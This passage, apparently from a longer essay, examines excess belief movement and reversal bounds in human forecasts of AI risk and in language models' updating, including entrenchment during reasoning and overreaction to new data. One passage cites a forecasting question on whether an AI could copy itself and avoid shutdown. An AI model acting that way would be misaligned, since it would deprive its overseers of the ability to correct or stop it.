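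Dorst thinks that real political opinions shift in this way. *Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization* restates his example before disputing his theory. A young man with no firm political views gives 50% to each of two unrelated claims, both of which Republicans tend to accept and Democrats to reject. He therefore gives 50% to the claim that they are both true or both false. He knows that he will soon join one party or the other. If he ends up at 90% on both claims, or at 10% on both, and still treats them as unrelated, he will give 82% to the claim that they are both true or both false. So he can predict that this belief will rise. The excess movement test would not detect the change, because the belief starts at 50%.

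A standard Bayesian would answer that these people are ignoring something they know. If the woman always sees the word when there is one, then not seeing it proves that there isn't one, and her confidence that there is a word should drop to zero. Dorst can reply that she doesn't know how reliably she spots words. She could find out by checking the answers to a few dozen puzzles, but a strategist has no such answers to check. Dorst writes in Phenomenal World that he can show such processes could be rational, but not that people's actual processes are.

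Even on his terms, many confident reversals are still suspicious. Suppose a woman is 80% sure of a verdict and trusts the belief she will hold in a year enough to let it guide her bets. She must now consider the verdict at most 20% likely if her belief falls to 20% or lower by then. Otherwise she would expect her later self to sell bets on the verdict for less than they are worth. The first step of the reversal bound requires only this condition, so her chance of being at 20% or below in a year is still at most 1/4.

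Her overall verdict can still swing widely while each separate judgement improves. Suppose a technology has 100 possible benefits and 100 possible harms, each with an even chance of being real, and the verdict depends on whether the real benefits outnumber the real harms. She recognises the real ones when she examines them and gives the others a probability of one third, as with the word puzzles. Half of each group turns out to be real.

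| What she has examined | Her probability that benefits outnumber harms |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 47% |
| 50 benefits | 88% |
| 50 benefits and all 100 harms | 5% |
| Everything | 46% |

Her movement is about 1.0, four times the most we should expect from a belief that starts near one half, and she ends as uncertain as she began. Yet each of her beliefs about a single benefit or harm moved towards the truth. Her overall view swings because of the order in which she studies the benefits and harms, since studying either side makes it seem larger.

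If she knows she has this tendency, she can foresee the swing and has no excuse for announcing 88% halfway through. If she does not know, Dorst's defence may show that no step in her reasoning was careless, but her verdict still depends on what she read last. She can reduce the swings without settling the philosophical dispute by examining equal numbers of benefits and harms before she gives a probability.

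## What records of human forecasts and AI strategy views show

Augenblick and Rabin tested for excess belief movement in the forecasts of 3,408 volunteers, a computer program that predicts baseball games, and the prices at a betting exchange. The volunteers' beliefs moved 20% more than their learning justified, a far smaller excess than that of a person who swings between 80% and 20%. The program and the exchange came closer to the rational value.

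### Volunteers, a baseball program and a betting exchange

| Record | Beliefs | Events | Average excess per step | Normalised excess movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geopolitical forecasters | 593,218 | 291 | 0.0137 | 1.20 |
| Fangraphs, baseball | 926,083 | 11,753 | −0.00022 | 0.931 |
| Betfair, five sports | 7,422,530 | 286,257 | 0.00036 | 1.046 |

These figures come from the working paper of 3 September 2019. The 2021 published version has the same three normalised figures, according to Grilo's *Exploring Metaculus’ community predictions* (2023).

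The volunteers came from the email lists of professional societies, research centres and alumni associations. Between 2011 and 2014 they gave probabilities for geopolitical events of their choice, in a tournament that paid them for taking part but not for accuracy. The average volunteer made 119 forecasts about 55 events, about two per event.

People made too few forecasts per event for constant wavering to explain the 1.20. Augenblick and Rabin added the outcome to each stream as a final belief, and their averages imply that about three fifths of the total excess comes from that last step, which means people's final forecasts were overconfident. The rest comes from changes between successive forecasts.

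Some volunteers consistently showed more excess movement than others. A person's excess in the first half of a year correlated at 0.23 with their excess in the second half, and at 0.71 among people who made more forecasts than average. For rational people the correlation would be zero. Noise in the reports could also produce excess movement, but to explain it, the errors at a belief of one half would need a standard deviation of 13 percentage points, which Augenblick and Rabin consider implausible.

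Fangraphs, a baseball statistics website, estimates each team's chance of winning after every play, based on how often teams in similar positions won past games. In a 2008 game, a home run that tied the score in the eighth inning raised the San Diego Padres' estimated chance of winning from 26.8% to 59.6%. Despite jumps like that, the average game in the data produced only 0.23 of movement, compared with the roughly 0.25 expected from a rational forecaster who starts near 50%.

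Augenblick and Rabin suggest three reasons why a sensible program might fail the test. First, baseball may have changed, so that a team with a late lead now wins more often than the old games suggest. The program would then underestimate the leading team's chances, which fits a figure below 1. Second, if the program defines "similar" games too narrowly, it has few games to count and its estimates fluctuate. Third, if it defines "similar" too broadly, it loses relevant information about earlier play. Suppose teams that lead 2–0 always win, but teams that lead 2–1 win only 75% of the time. A program that uses only the current score will drop from 100% to 75% when the opponent scores, even though a team that has led 2–0 is certain to win. Losing information in this way normally adds movement, so it is a less likely explanation for a figure below 1.

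Betfair is a British exchange where people bet against each other. Augenblick and Rabin used bets on the winner, placed during play, and kept only the first trade in each minute. Much of the small excess came from tiny trades. Without trades below 1% of the average size, the normalised figure fell from 1.046 to 1.012, and without those below 10% it fell to 1.004. With the 1% cut, baseball's figure was 1.02, closer to the rational value than the Fangraphs program's, but American football's was 1.16. Errors that cancel out can also produce a figure near 1, as Augenblick and colleagues found in betting prices.

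On the exchange, other traders can profit from a mistaken price within minutes, and every game ends the same day. A strategist working alone on the effects of AI policy has neither advantage and is more like the volunteers, except that the volunteers eventually found out whether they were right.

### Better forecasters take smaller steps

Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Small steps to accuracy*, studied 515 forecasters from the same tournament, so their results are a closer look at largely the same people, not an independent confirmation. They measured how often and by how much each person revised forecasts, then checked whether those habits predicted accuracy on different questions.

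People who made frequent, small changes to their forecasts scored 0.29, while those who made rare, large changes scored 0.43, on a scale where 0 is perfect and a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.5. The average participant made two forecasts per question and moved 20 percentage points at a time. "Superforecasters", the 2% with the best scores each season, later made five forecasts per question and moved 11 points at a time. The size of a person's changes was very stable, with a correlation of 0.79 between one set of questions and another.

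Forecasters who made small revisions had more accurate first forecasts, and so had less to correct. Those who revised often started out no better than others but ended up more accurate, and they also read more news on the tournament's website. Those who re-entered the same number tended to be slightly less accurate.

On Augenblick and Rabin's measure, the forecasters as a whole moved too much, and only those who made small changes moved about the right amount. Yet when Atanasov and colleagues recalculated the forecasts with every change 30% smaller, the final forecasts became up to 4% less accurate. Making every change 20 to 30% larger improved accuracy by 0.3%. About 65% of forecasters would have done better with larger changes, and 25% with smaller ones.

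A bad first forecast can produce both of these seemingly contradictory results. Suppose someone says 90% when her evidence supports only 50%, then partly corrects herself and says 70%. She has moved half as far as she should, yet her excess movement is (2 × 0.9 − 1) × (0.9 − 0.7) = 0.16. Had she gone all the way to 50%, it would have been 0.32. The test correctly detects a problem, but she needs to start from a better forecast rather than respond less to evidence.

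Training seems to improve accuracy partly by leading forecasters to make smaller changes to their forecasts. The tournament randomly assigned about half its participants to an hour of instruction, which taught them to start from how often similar events had happened and to average estimates from different sources. The training improved accuracy by 8 to 10%. Trained forecasters also made changes that were 12% smaller, although the instructors never told them to take small steps. Atanasov and colleagues attribute 29% of the gain in accuracy to these smaller changes.

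A strategist whose record shows many large swings should therefore check her first estimate carefully before discounting new arguments. That estimate is harder to check for AI than for elections or coups, because few past cases resemble the arrival of very capable AI. Atanasov and colleagues also warn that their findings may not apply to fields such as drug trials, where news comes in a few large pieces.

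### Movement and accuracy on Metaculus

Metaculus is a website where anyone can post forecasts, which it combines into a "community prediction" for each question. In March 2023 Grilo collected these predictions for 5,335 questions and measured their movement during the second half of each question's life. On the 1,374 questions where he could measure accuracy, predictions that moved more tended to have larger errors, with a correlation of 0.26. The correlation was similar among 33 questions about AI, at 0.28, but with so few questions it could easily be chance. Excess movement correlated with error at 0.36 on the AI questions, which is less likely to be chance.

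One reader of the analysis remarked that, at face value, updating makes predictions worse. Others offered more ordinary explanations. Questions with surprising twists are almost by definition harder, and they also make people revise more. Early forecasters may have been wrong, though Grilo had tried to limit this effect by ignoring the first half of the time each question was open. The evidence may also have been biased, since a crowd that reads only one side's material will move further from the truth the more it reads.

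Even perfect forecasters would produce a correlation like this. Suppose a rational person is 80% sure of each of two propositions. She stays at 80% on the first until it turns out to be true, so her squared error is 0.04 throughout. She drops to 20% on the second halfway through, and it turns out to be false. Her squared error on it is 0.64 for the first half and 0.04 for the second, an average of 0.34. The belief that moved more has the larger error.

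Atanasov and colleagues avoided most of this problem. They compared forecasters who answered the same question and measured habits and accuracy on separate questions, so a hard question could not make one person look worse than another. This makes their evidence that large steps indicate poor forecasting much stronger than the Metaculus correlation.

Grilo also tested whether the community predictions moved too much, and could not reject that they were rational. However, he tested each question separately and averaged the results. A typical question moved by only about 0.02, far below the total movement of 3 that Augenblick and Rabin recommend. His average ratio of movement to uncertainty reduction was a meaningless −43, because uncertainty hardly changed on some questions.

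His average movement divided by his average uncertainty reduction, the ratio Augenblick and Rabin use, is 1.25 for all questions and 1.52 for the 199 about AI. His forecasts on the AI questions moved by about 4.4 in total, which would be just enough for a pooled test if the questions were independent, but questions about AI seldom are. Some were also about dates or amounts, for which p(1 − p) is a poor measure of uncertainty. The 1.52 is therefore a reason to look more closely, but it isn't enough to conclude that he moved too much.

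A community prediction can also move because different people contribute to it. If optimists answer in January and pessimists in June, the prediction falls even though nobody has changed their mind. An organisation's position can shift in the same way, since a new director may reverse a policy she never supported.

### When a forecast drifts in one direction

Some forecasts move in the same direction for months. This drift can be rational, though people often take it as proof of slow or stubborn thinking. For example, someone who fears a disaster within ten years can rationally become slightly less worried after every quiet week.

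This can happen without a deadline. Someone who is 70% sure of a claim thinks it is probably true, and if it is, most new evidence should support it. She might expect to rise to 74% with a probability of three quarters and fall to 58% with a probability of one quarter, so her expected belief stays at 70%. If the evidence supports the claim, she becomes more confident and more likely to see support next time. This drift away from one half lowers her excess movement.

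A crowd can keep moving towards one person's opinion even if its own forecasts were more accurate than hers. Suppose the crowd correctly gives each of ten events a 90% chance, while she gives each 99%. Nine of the events happen, and each time the crowd moves towards her view. But her average squared error is 0.098 and the crowd's is 0.090, because she was almost certain of the tenth event, which didn't happen. People who worried early about AI, or who dismissed the worry early, therefore need to compare all their forecasts with the outcomes to know whether they forecast well.

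A rise from a very low probability, by contrast, adds to excess movement because it moves towards one half. Carlsmith describes how many people who had not worried about AI become much more worried after trying a newly released model such as GPT-4. This makes sense if the model surprised them, but if they had expected AI to improve about that fast, they should have been worried already.

He noticed the same thing in himself. In April 2023 he read a paper about 25 artificial agents that lived in a simulated town and organised a Valentine's Day party, and he felt more inclined to believe that he was living in a simulation. Yet a year earlier he would have said he was very likely to see something like it. His explanation is that people can accept a prediction intellectually before it feels real to them, and their beliefs shift when it does.

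Even so, a person can rationally expect her worry to grow a little. Carlsmith credits Katja Grace with the example of a boat on a river. There is an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead, and one waterfall in ten is big enough to kill, so the risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign a mile downstream will say so. If the passengers go a mile and see no sign, the risk rises to 10%, and they could be 80% sure beforehand that this would happen. A person who thinks advanced AI is likely, and probably safe, is in a similar position. She may grow more worried as the technology approaches, but a jump from 8% to 50% would need some other explanation.

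Someone with a very low estimate must think it is very unlikely to rise much. The philosopher David Thorstad once put the risk at one in five million, a figure he has since called too generous. Anyone who holds that estimate can give at most a 1 in 10,000 chance that it will ever reach 0.2%. Suppose a sceptic says she will treat the risk as negligible until a leading journal publishes the case for it, and that such a paper would raise her estimate to 1%. If she thinks there is a 10% chance of such a paper, her estimate today must be at least 0.1%.

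Carlsmith more than doubled his 5% estimate soon after he published it in 2021. If it rose to exactly 10%, the movement was only 0.0025, but his uncertainty rose from 0.0475 to 0.09, so the excess was 0.045. In 2021 he should have put the chance of a rise that large at no more than 50%. One such rise is far too little evidence to show bad reasoning, and he allows that he may have received enough evidence to justify it. But he thinks he may have been wrong in 2021, and that it is better to say "oops" than to hold a new estimate down for the sake of consistency. This seems right. Excess movement is a reason to examine how a person reasons, but she would add a second error if she kept a number she no longer believed in order to improve her record.

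### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

Carlsmith is one person, but in April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute recorded how a group responded to a long exchange of arguments about AI. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the exchange between 11 people who were worried that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who were not. The worried participants were experts in the field, and nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. They read, wrote and held video calls for eight weeks. The median time spent was 31 hours in the worried group and 80 hours among the sceptics.

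| Group | Median risk at the start | Median risk at the end | Excess movement, from the medians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried | 25% | 20% | −0.025 |
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% | +0.0002 |

Many participants did not attribute even these small changes to the arguments. They could summarise the other side's case well, so misunderstanding is not a good explanation for the remaining gap. The last column treats each median as though it were one person's belief. It would also not show anyone who changed their mind in week three and changed it back in week six.

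The small changes over eight weeks don't show that either group was closed-minded. A person who puts the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 25% should expect a total movement of 0.1875 by the time the answer is known. A fall to 20% accounts for 1.3% of that total, in eight weeks out of about 4,000, which would be rather fast if evidence arrived evenly over the century. The sceptics moved much less, even relative to their smaller expected total, but when a risk is very low, nearly all the expected movement comes from rare, large jumps.

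One reader argued that the result counts heavily against the worried side, because long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, and one that fails to move people with excellent forecasting records is probably not good enough to be an exception. But the sceptics generally gave little weight to theoretical arguments about AI and said they would respond to demonstrations of dangerous abilities. If hardly any argument would have moved them, their lack of movement is weak evidence about the quality of these arguments.

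The groups also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would bring them closer together. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer to one of the best questions would close only about 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap for the median pair. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform humans at nearly all economically valuable thinking by 2100, but they differed on what would happen afterwards. The worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

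A sceptic whose final estimate is 0.12% can rationally give at most a 0.6% chance to ever reaching 20%, whereas a worried person whose final estimate is 20% can give up to an 80% chance to ending at 0.12% or below. Both groups should therefore think the sceptics will probably never reach the worried group's present estimate.

Accuracy on other questions has not yet shown which group deserves more trust. In an earlier, larger project, 169 superforecasters and experts made predictions in 2022 about AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate on 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025.

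The eight weeks of argument are also relevant to the reversals described earlier, because the 22 participants did not talk each other into large swings. But they were estimating one risk with a fixed definition, most had opposing views to defend, and nobody asked them whether a particular action would make things better. A person can keep her estimate of the risk of catastrophe at 20% while her opinion of a policy flips every month, because the policy's effect also depends on politics, timing and other people's reactions.

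### Testing a series of AI timelines

People who follow AI often state the year they expect it to reach some level of ability. A year has no natural maximum, so the test also requires the variance of the forecast. Suppose a forecaster's expected year for a clearly defined kind of AI was 2050 in January 2022, then 2041, 2036, 2038 and 2034 in the following Januaries. Her forecast changed by −9, −5, +2 and −4 years, and the squares of these changes add up to 126.

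In 2026 her forecast has a standard deviation of six years, a variance of 36. Whether she moved too much depends on how unsure she was in 2022.

| Standard deviation in 2022 | Fall in variance | Movement divided by fall in variance |
|---|---|---|
| 8 years | 64 − 36 = 28 | 4.5 |
| 12 years | 144 − 36 = 108 | 1.2 |
| 20 years | 400 − 36 = 364 | 0.35 |

The same announced dates make her look erratic if her initial standard deviation was eight years, and almost sluggish if it was twenty. Even the eight-year case is only weak evidence of excess movement. If she was updating rationally, her expected movement could not exceed her initial variance of 64, so the chance of reaching 126 was at most 64/126, or about half. A list of headline dates without ranges can't be tested for excess movement.

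Grilo had to supply a scale for these questions, and used the range of answers that Metaculus allowed. If a question permits any year from 2020 to 2200 and the forecast is 2050, his formula sets the variance at 4,500 (a standard deviation of 67 years), the largest possible for that forecast and range. A forecaster with a realistic range of uncertainty could therefore move by ten years every few months without being flagged for excess movement.

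Timelines also tend to slip later even when forecasters reason correctly. Suppose a breakthrough has a 5% chance of happening in each year, starting with the next. The expected wait is 20 years and the variance is 380. If a year passes with no breakthrough, the expected wait is still 20 years, so the expected date has moved one year later. The forecaster is right to keep saying that the breakthrough is 20 years away, though critics may mock this. There was a 95% chance that the date would move one year later and a 5% chance that it would move 19 years earlier, so the expected change was zero. The expected squared change is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 361 = 19, which equals the expected fall in variance, 5% of 380.

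Many forecasters publish a median, the year by which they think the event has an even chance of happening. The variance test applies to the mean, which may move differently from the median. If the event might never happen, the mean does not exist. It is simpler to record the probability that the event happens by each of several fixed dates, such as 2030, 2040 and 2060, and test those probabilities as ordinary yes-or-no beliefs.

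### When only the verdict is on record

Carlsmith revised a probability from a known starting point at a roughly known date, but did not reverse a verdict. Someone who doubles her estimate of the risk may favour the same policies, only more strongly. When a person or organisation publicly switches from "this helps" to "this harms", the change of side may be the only thing on record.

A foundation might support publishing the weights of AI models in 2021, oppose it in 2023 and support it again in 2025. If it was 80% sure each time, the probability of two such reversals was at most 6%. The limit rises to 44% if it was 60% sure each time, and to 67% if it was 55% sure. An observer who knows only the dates and positions therefore can't tell a serious fault from ordinary caution about a close question. The observer could learn more if the foundation had adopted a rule in advance to change policy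 only when it was at least 80% sure that the present one was wrong. Each change would then show that its belief had moved by at least a known amount.

A whole field can also reverse itself. Atanasov and colleagues mention nutrition science, which has swung widely on whether saturated fat or sugar is more dangerous, and suggest that such swings may indicate a shortage of reliable evidence. AI strategy has even less reliable evidence, so large swings there would not be surprising, but they would still mean that people had been too sure of themselves between swings.

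It also matters whether the person attributes the change to an event or an argument. An event has a date and other witnesses, so if a cyberattack turned her against publishing model weights, an observer can ask how likely she had thought such an attack was and whether others who had shared her view moved as far. With an argument, an observer can ask how long it had been in circulation. If she reversed her view in 2025 because of an objection that critics had raised in 2021, she has to explain why it deserved little weight then and decisive weight now. She may have a good answer, such as never having read it. Carlsmith's doubts about his 5% also came from an argument.

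The questions that Rosenberg and colleagues collected suggest a better kind of record, because participants considered before the event how much each answer would change their minds. Suppose a participant puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%, and the chance that testers will find dangerous abilities by 2030 also at 20%. She says she would raise her risk estimate to 24% if they do and lower it to 19% if they don't. Her numbers are consistent, because 0.2 × 24% + 0.8 × 19% = 20%. If the testers do find such abilities and she goes to 50%, either she has learned a great deal else by then or she misjudged how she would react. Before an election, a new law or the release of a model, a strategist could likewise write down how each outcome would change her probability that a policy does good, and later compare her belief with what she wrote.

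## What the test shows about language models

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, are easier to test than human strategists, who change their minds only a few times a year and remember their earlier answers. A researcher can estimate a model's probability after every step of its reasoning, ask it the same question a hundred times in separate conversations, or present the same arguments in a different order. "Belief" here means only the probability that a model's output expresses.

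The results so far seem to conflict. Models that reason without new information tend to become more confident in their first view, while models that receive new data change their beliefs too much.

### The Martingale Score

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, fitted a straight line to a model's changes of belief across many questions:

change in belief = M × earlier belief + constant + error

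The slope M, called the Martingale Score, averages zero for a rational reasoner because of the martingale property. If M is positive, high beliefs tend to rise further and low ones tend to fall further, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. With M at 0.1, for example, a model's belief might rise by three percentage points on average when it starts at 80% and fall by three when it starts at 20%.

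A positive slope usually goes with negative excess movement. The rise from 80% to 83% has an excess of 0.6 × (−0.03) = −0.018. Neither the slope nor excess movement detects a uniform shift in beliefs. If every belief rises by five points, the constant absorbs the change and M stays at zero.

He and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, on three kinds of question. Some were forecasting questions from Metaculus and the betting market Polymarket. Others were opinions from r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people post a view and invite counterarguments. For the rest, the models used a paper's abstract and reviews to judge whether a machine-learning conference had accepted it. The models either reasoned step by step or debated a copy of themselves, with no special instruction, an instruction to doubt their own opinion, or an instruction to argue only for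 it.

With step-by-step reasoning, the slope was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, question type and instruction. For a single step of reasoning, it averaged 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for conference papers and 0.103 for opinions. If a slope of 0.103 held for ten steps and pushed beliefs away from 50%, a model that started at 60% would end at about 77% on average without learning anything new. With the forecast slope of 0.037, it would end at about 64%.

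Telling the models to doubt themselves barely helped, lowering the average slope from 0.075 to 0.072. Debate worked better on forecasts, where 12 of the 18 slopes were negative and none was statistically distinguishable from zero. DeepSeek R1 was the least prone to entrenchment and the only one of the six models trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length. Most leading developers now train models this way, so the averages may overstate the problem in current models.

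A positive slope can reflect good reasoning if a model's first answers are too close to 50% and should move towards 0% or 100%. But on the forecasting questions, setups with steeper slopes in either direction had larger errors. On the fitted line, forecasts were slightly better than a constant 50% at a slope of zero and worse than a constant 50% at a slope of 0.04. He et al. conclude that entrenchment harms accuracy. That is plausible, but an instruction to ignore the other side could both steepen the slope and make the forecasts less accurate, without one causing the other.

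The opinion questions are the most like strategy of the three kinds, because the model has only arguments to go on. They are also where the score is hardest to interpret. No event will settle most of these opinions, so it is unclear what it means to give one a 70% probability.

### Reading a belief from a transcript

He et al. gave the reasoning model's transcript to a judge, usually GPT-4o, which stated its own probability after each step; they did not ask the reasoning model for its probabilities. The numbers therefore measure how far the reasoning would convince the judge. GPT-4o's ratings correlated with other models' ratings at about 0.75 to 0.78, and with those of two human raters, who each rated about twenty problems, at 0.88 and 0.72.

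Agreement among the judges cannot rule out an error they all share. Each judge receives the whole transcript at once, so it can read the ending before it rates the beginning. Its instructions are to consider only the current and earlier steps, but it may not fully follow them. If knowing the ending pulls the early ratings towards the conclusion, even a perfectly rational reasoner will look entrenched.

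Even a small leak of later steps into the judge's ratings could produce much of the average slope for forecasts. If a rational reasoner's beliefs vary across questions with a standard deviation of 20 points and typically change by 10 points per step, a judge that shifts each rating a tenth of the way towards the next one would produce a slope of about 0.02, more than half that average. Researchers could check for this by showing the judge one step at a time.

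Random errors in the ratings have the opposite effect, because a rating that is too high by chance will probably be followed by a lower one. For the same rational reasoner, independent errors of eight points would produce a slope of about −0.14. Such errors therefore cannot explain the positive slopes and may have hidden some of the entrenchment.

Asking the model directly for a probability has its own problems. *Hearsay or Fact?*, a 2026 paper on how framing affects models' probabilities, notes that a model already at 100% cannot go higher when favourable evidence arrives. Its probability can only stay the same or fall, which may look like overreaction. The paper also cites evidence that reasoning models rarely give probabilities near 50%.

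Rewording a question can change a model's answer as much as new evidence can. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports answers that Gemini 2.5 Pro gave in separate chats, on a low reasoning setting. The model put the chance of at least 1,000 deaths in a conflict between India and Pakistan before 2027 at 3%, but the chance of the death toll reaching four figures at 10%. If a researcher treated these as successive reports of one belief, the excess movement would be 0.066, over twice the uncertainty of a belief at 3%. The model also gave a Democrat a 50% chance of winning the 2028 presidential election and everybody else a combined 55%. Anyone who reruns a question should therefore keep the wording fixed and average several answers.

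Some researchers measure a model's beliefs without relying on what it states. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) takes beliefs from the probabilities a model assigns to the possible answers before it produces one. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), models' internal beliefs followed Bayes' rule more closely than their stated beliefs did in the early rounds of the games, but the match worsened as the games went on. A test of stated beliefs might therefore make a model look less rational than it is, and a short test might miss errors that appear only in a long deliberation.

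### Too much movement in the laboratory

*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, by Akke and colleagues, gave models something new to learn at each step. Five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, searched for the best protein variant, chemical recipe or material. One task had 1,728 combinations of base, ligand, solvent, concentration and temperature. The model chose ten small batches of experiments, receiving the results of each before choosing the next. A judge read the model's reasoning at each step and estimated how likely each option, such as a particular solvent, was to belong to the best combination.

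Even after the noise correction, excess movement was positive and the slope negative at every step. Options that a model favoured tended to lose probability when results arrived. Beliefs moved about three times as much after the first batch of results as after the average later batch. A larger first move is reasonable on its own, since the first results should usually be more informative than later ones. But the first step also showed excess movement, and Akke and colleagues suspect that the first data overwrite most of what a model believed.

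The judge may account for some of this. Its probabilities were overconfident compared with the true results, and Akke and colleagues could not tell whether the judge or the models were responsible for the overconfidence. If the judge treated every "probably" as near certainty, a sound reasoner would seem to exaggerate evidence. The noise correction does not remove this error because it only removes random ones.

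Models also do not always act on the beliefs they state, a problem that *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) examines. Akke and colleagues therefore inferred a second set of beliefs from the experiments each model chose, and found the same overreaction. Choices can change without beliefs changing, since a chemist who tries one solvent today and another tomorrow may be gathering information. But the models explored little and mostly chose combinations close to ones they had already tested, so exploration is unlikely to explain the whole result.

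These tasks differ greatly from AI strategy because the options were fixed and each batch brought measurements that bore directly on the question. They are relevant because they show that a model with plenty of background knowledge can still give too much weight to a few new observations.

### Why the two results differ

Random noise biases both measures toward overreaction. Akke and colleagues found overreaction after correcting for noise, and He and colleagues found entrenchment without correcting for it, so noise does not explain why their results conflict.

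Akke and colleagues tested whether models change their beliefs less on subjects they know well. They replaced the names of chemicals with labels such as "ligand_1", and then removed the chemistry altogether, so that the models chose among options such as "Lamborghini", "birch" and "bird". The models overreacted to a similar degree in every version, so prior knowledge made little difference in these tasks. A model may still hold a view about morality or politics more firmly than a view about solvents.

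A more promising explanation is the source of each step. In He and colleagues' step-by-step experiments, the model wrote every new step itself, whereas in the laboratory tasks the results came from outside. One reasoner could easily show both faults, talking herself further into a view as she thinks and then abandoning it too readily when someone presents a new argument.

The two faults would partly cancel in the test but make her reversals larger. Suppose thinking moves her from 70% to 80%, and an essay then moves her to 20%. The first step has an excess of −0.04 and the second +0.36, for a total of 0.32. A fall straight from 70% to 20% would have an excess of 0.20. If she recorded her probability only before and after the essay, she could not tell whether the essay or her earlier thinking was more to blame, so she should also record it before she starts to think.

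### Answers under challenge

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) examined both tendencies in one experiment. The researchers asked a model to choose between two possible latitudes for a city, then told it which one another model had supposedly chosen and how accurate that model was. In half the cases, they left the model no record of its first answer but still knew how confident it had been, a combination that would be impossible with a person.

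The main model, Gemma 3 12B, changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% of the time when it was visible. In the second case, it changed its answer only when the other model disagreed. Seeing its first answer also made it more confident in that answer, even though it had gained no new evidence.

Yet Kumaran and colleagues found that several models, including GPT-4o and o1-preview, gave too much weight to disagreement. A rational reasoner who is 75% sure of her answer, and hears that a source with 70% accuracy disagrees, should become 56% sure and keep her answer. The models lost more confidence than this kind of calculation justifies, and reacted less strongly to advice that agreed with them. This fits the idea that a model's own text entrenches its view while outside opposition moves it too far. But the test used questions about latitude, which have definite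 answers, and stated how accurate the advice was. Most objections to a strategy come with neither a definite answer nor a stated accuracy.

Experiments on political opinions use more relevant questions but provide less evidence about rationality. In *Echoes of Agreement* (2025), models moved towards whichever side the supplied arguments supported, and sometimes reversed their position, for example on questions about punishment. A rational reasoner would also move towards a good argument, so the direction of the change does not show that it was too large.

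Very familiar arguments would make a sharper test. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method of inferring a model's stance, then prompting it again with a brief argument for the other side. One such argument is that Russia invaded Ukraine to stop NATO. This argument almost certainly appears many times in a model's training data, so repeating it should hardly change the model's stance, and a reversal would be difficult to justify.

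Scoring can also discard the confidence levels required for the test. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026), a judge marks each round of a debate with a 1 if the model has reversed its opening position and a 0 if it has not. A researcher can count reversals from these marks but can't compare the count with the reversal bound, which depends on how confident the model was each time.

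Models sometimes settle into a position when they argue instead of going back and forth. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) rated models' positions on a five-point scale as they talked to each other. Without assigned sides, each model settled at its own typical level and did not grow steadily more extreme. Grok 4.1 settled on the supportive side and Claude Haiku below the midpoint. When the researchers assigned sides, a GPT model told to oppose the proposal became more supportive as the conversation went on, though it may have been abandoning a role rather than changing a belief.

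### Forecasts that lag behind the news

*FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) replayed the news from January to March 2026, one day at a time, to models whose training data ended earlier. The models could search the articles published so far and revise their forecasts on 330 questions at any time.

The best model, GPT 5.5, ended with the right outcome as its top choice on 24.8% of questions. When Goel and colleagues asked it each question afresh, one day before the answer became known, it got 31.2% right. It apparently failed to make full use of the news when it already had a forecast. The comparison is imperfect, because asking afresh also prompted the model to concentrate on one question at a time.

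A second experiment shows more clearly how strongly bad opening forecasts influence later ones. Goel and colleagues gave every model the opening forecasts of the weakest one, Qwen3.6 Plus. After three months of news, all of them still scored worse than if they had made no forecasts, even though the simulation repeatedly showed them that their scores were negative. GPT 5.5 had scored well when it started from its own forecasts.

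Models sometimes treated reasons they had written in their notes weeks earlier as established facts, which led to overconfident mistakes. But the three models that Goel and colleagues tested without notes did worse. When a search turned up only weak or old evidence, a model with notes often kept a sensible earlier estimate, while a model without them tended to reason from scratch and move too far towards a plausible alternative. A strategist who keeps a diary may face the same trade-off, and could reduce the risk of overconfidence by recording how strong each reason seemed as well as what she concluded.

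FutureSim does not report excess movement, and its results do not necessarily contradict the laboratory results. A forecaster who corrects an overconfident start by too little still has positive excess movement, as in the earlier example of a move from 90% to 70%. Goel and colleagues could check whether the results conflict by calculating excess movement from the forecasts the models submitted. For strategy, the experiment is most informative about the danger of a poor first estimate. It is less informative about reversals, because its questions resolved within three months and arguments about the far future do not.

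### Weak and strong evidence in models

Like people, models show signs of overreacting to weak evidence. In one story from *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026), a coworker may have influenced a promotion committee. The models rated a connection higher when records proved it than when the evidence was ambiguous, but their ratings for ambiguous evidence were still too high.

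Larger models do better on some tests of belief. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave twelve older models questions that psychologists had used to reveal errors in people. Gemini 1.5 Pro usually gave the rational answer to all ten questions about beliefs, GPT-4 to eight, and the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash to five. The answers to such well-known questions may be in the models' training data, so a forecasting task with new numbers is more informative. After seeing forty values of a fluctuating quantity, smaller models overestimated how long the latest highs and lows would last, as people do, while the larger models' forecasts were close to correct.

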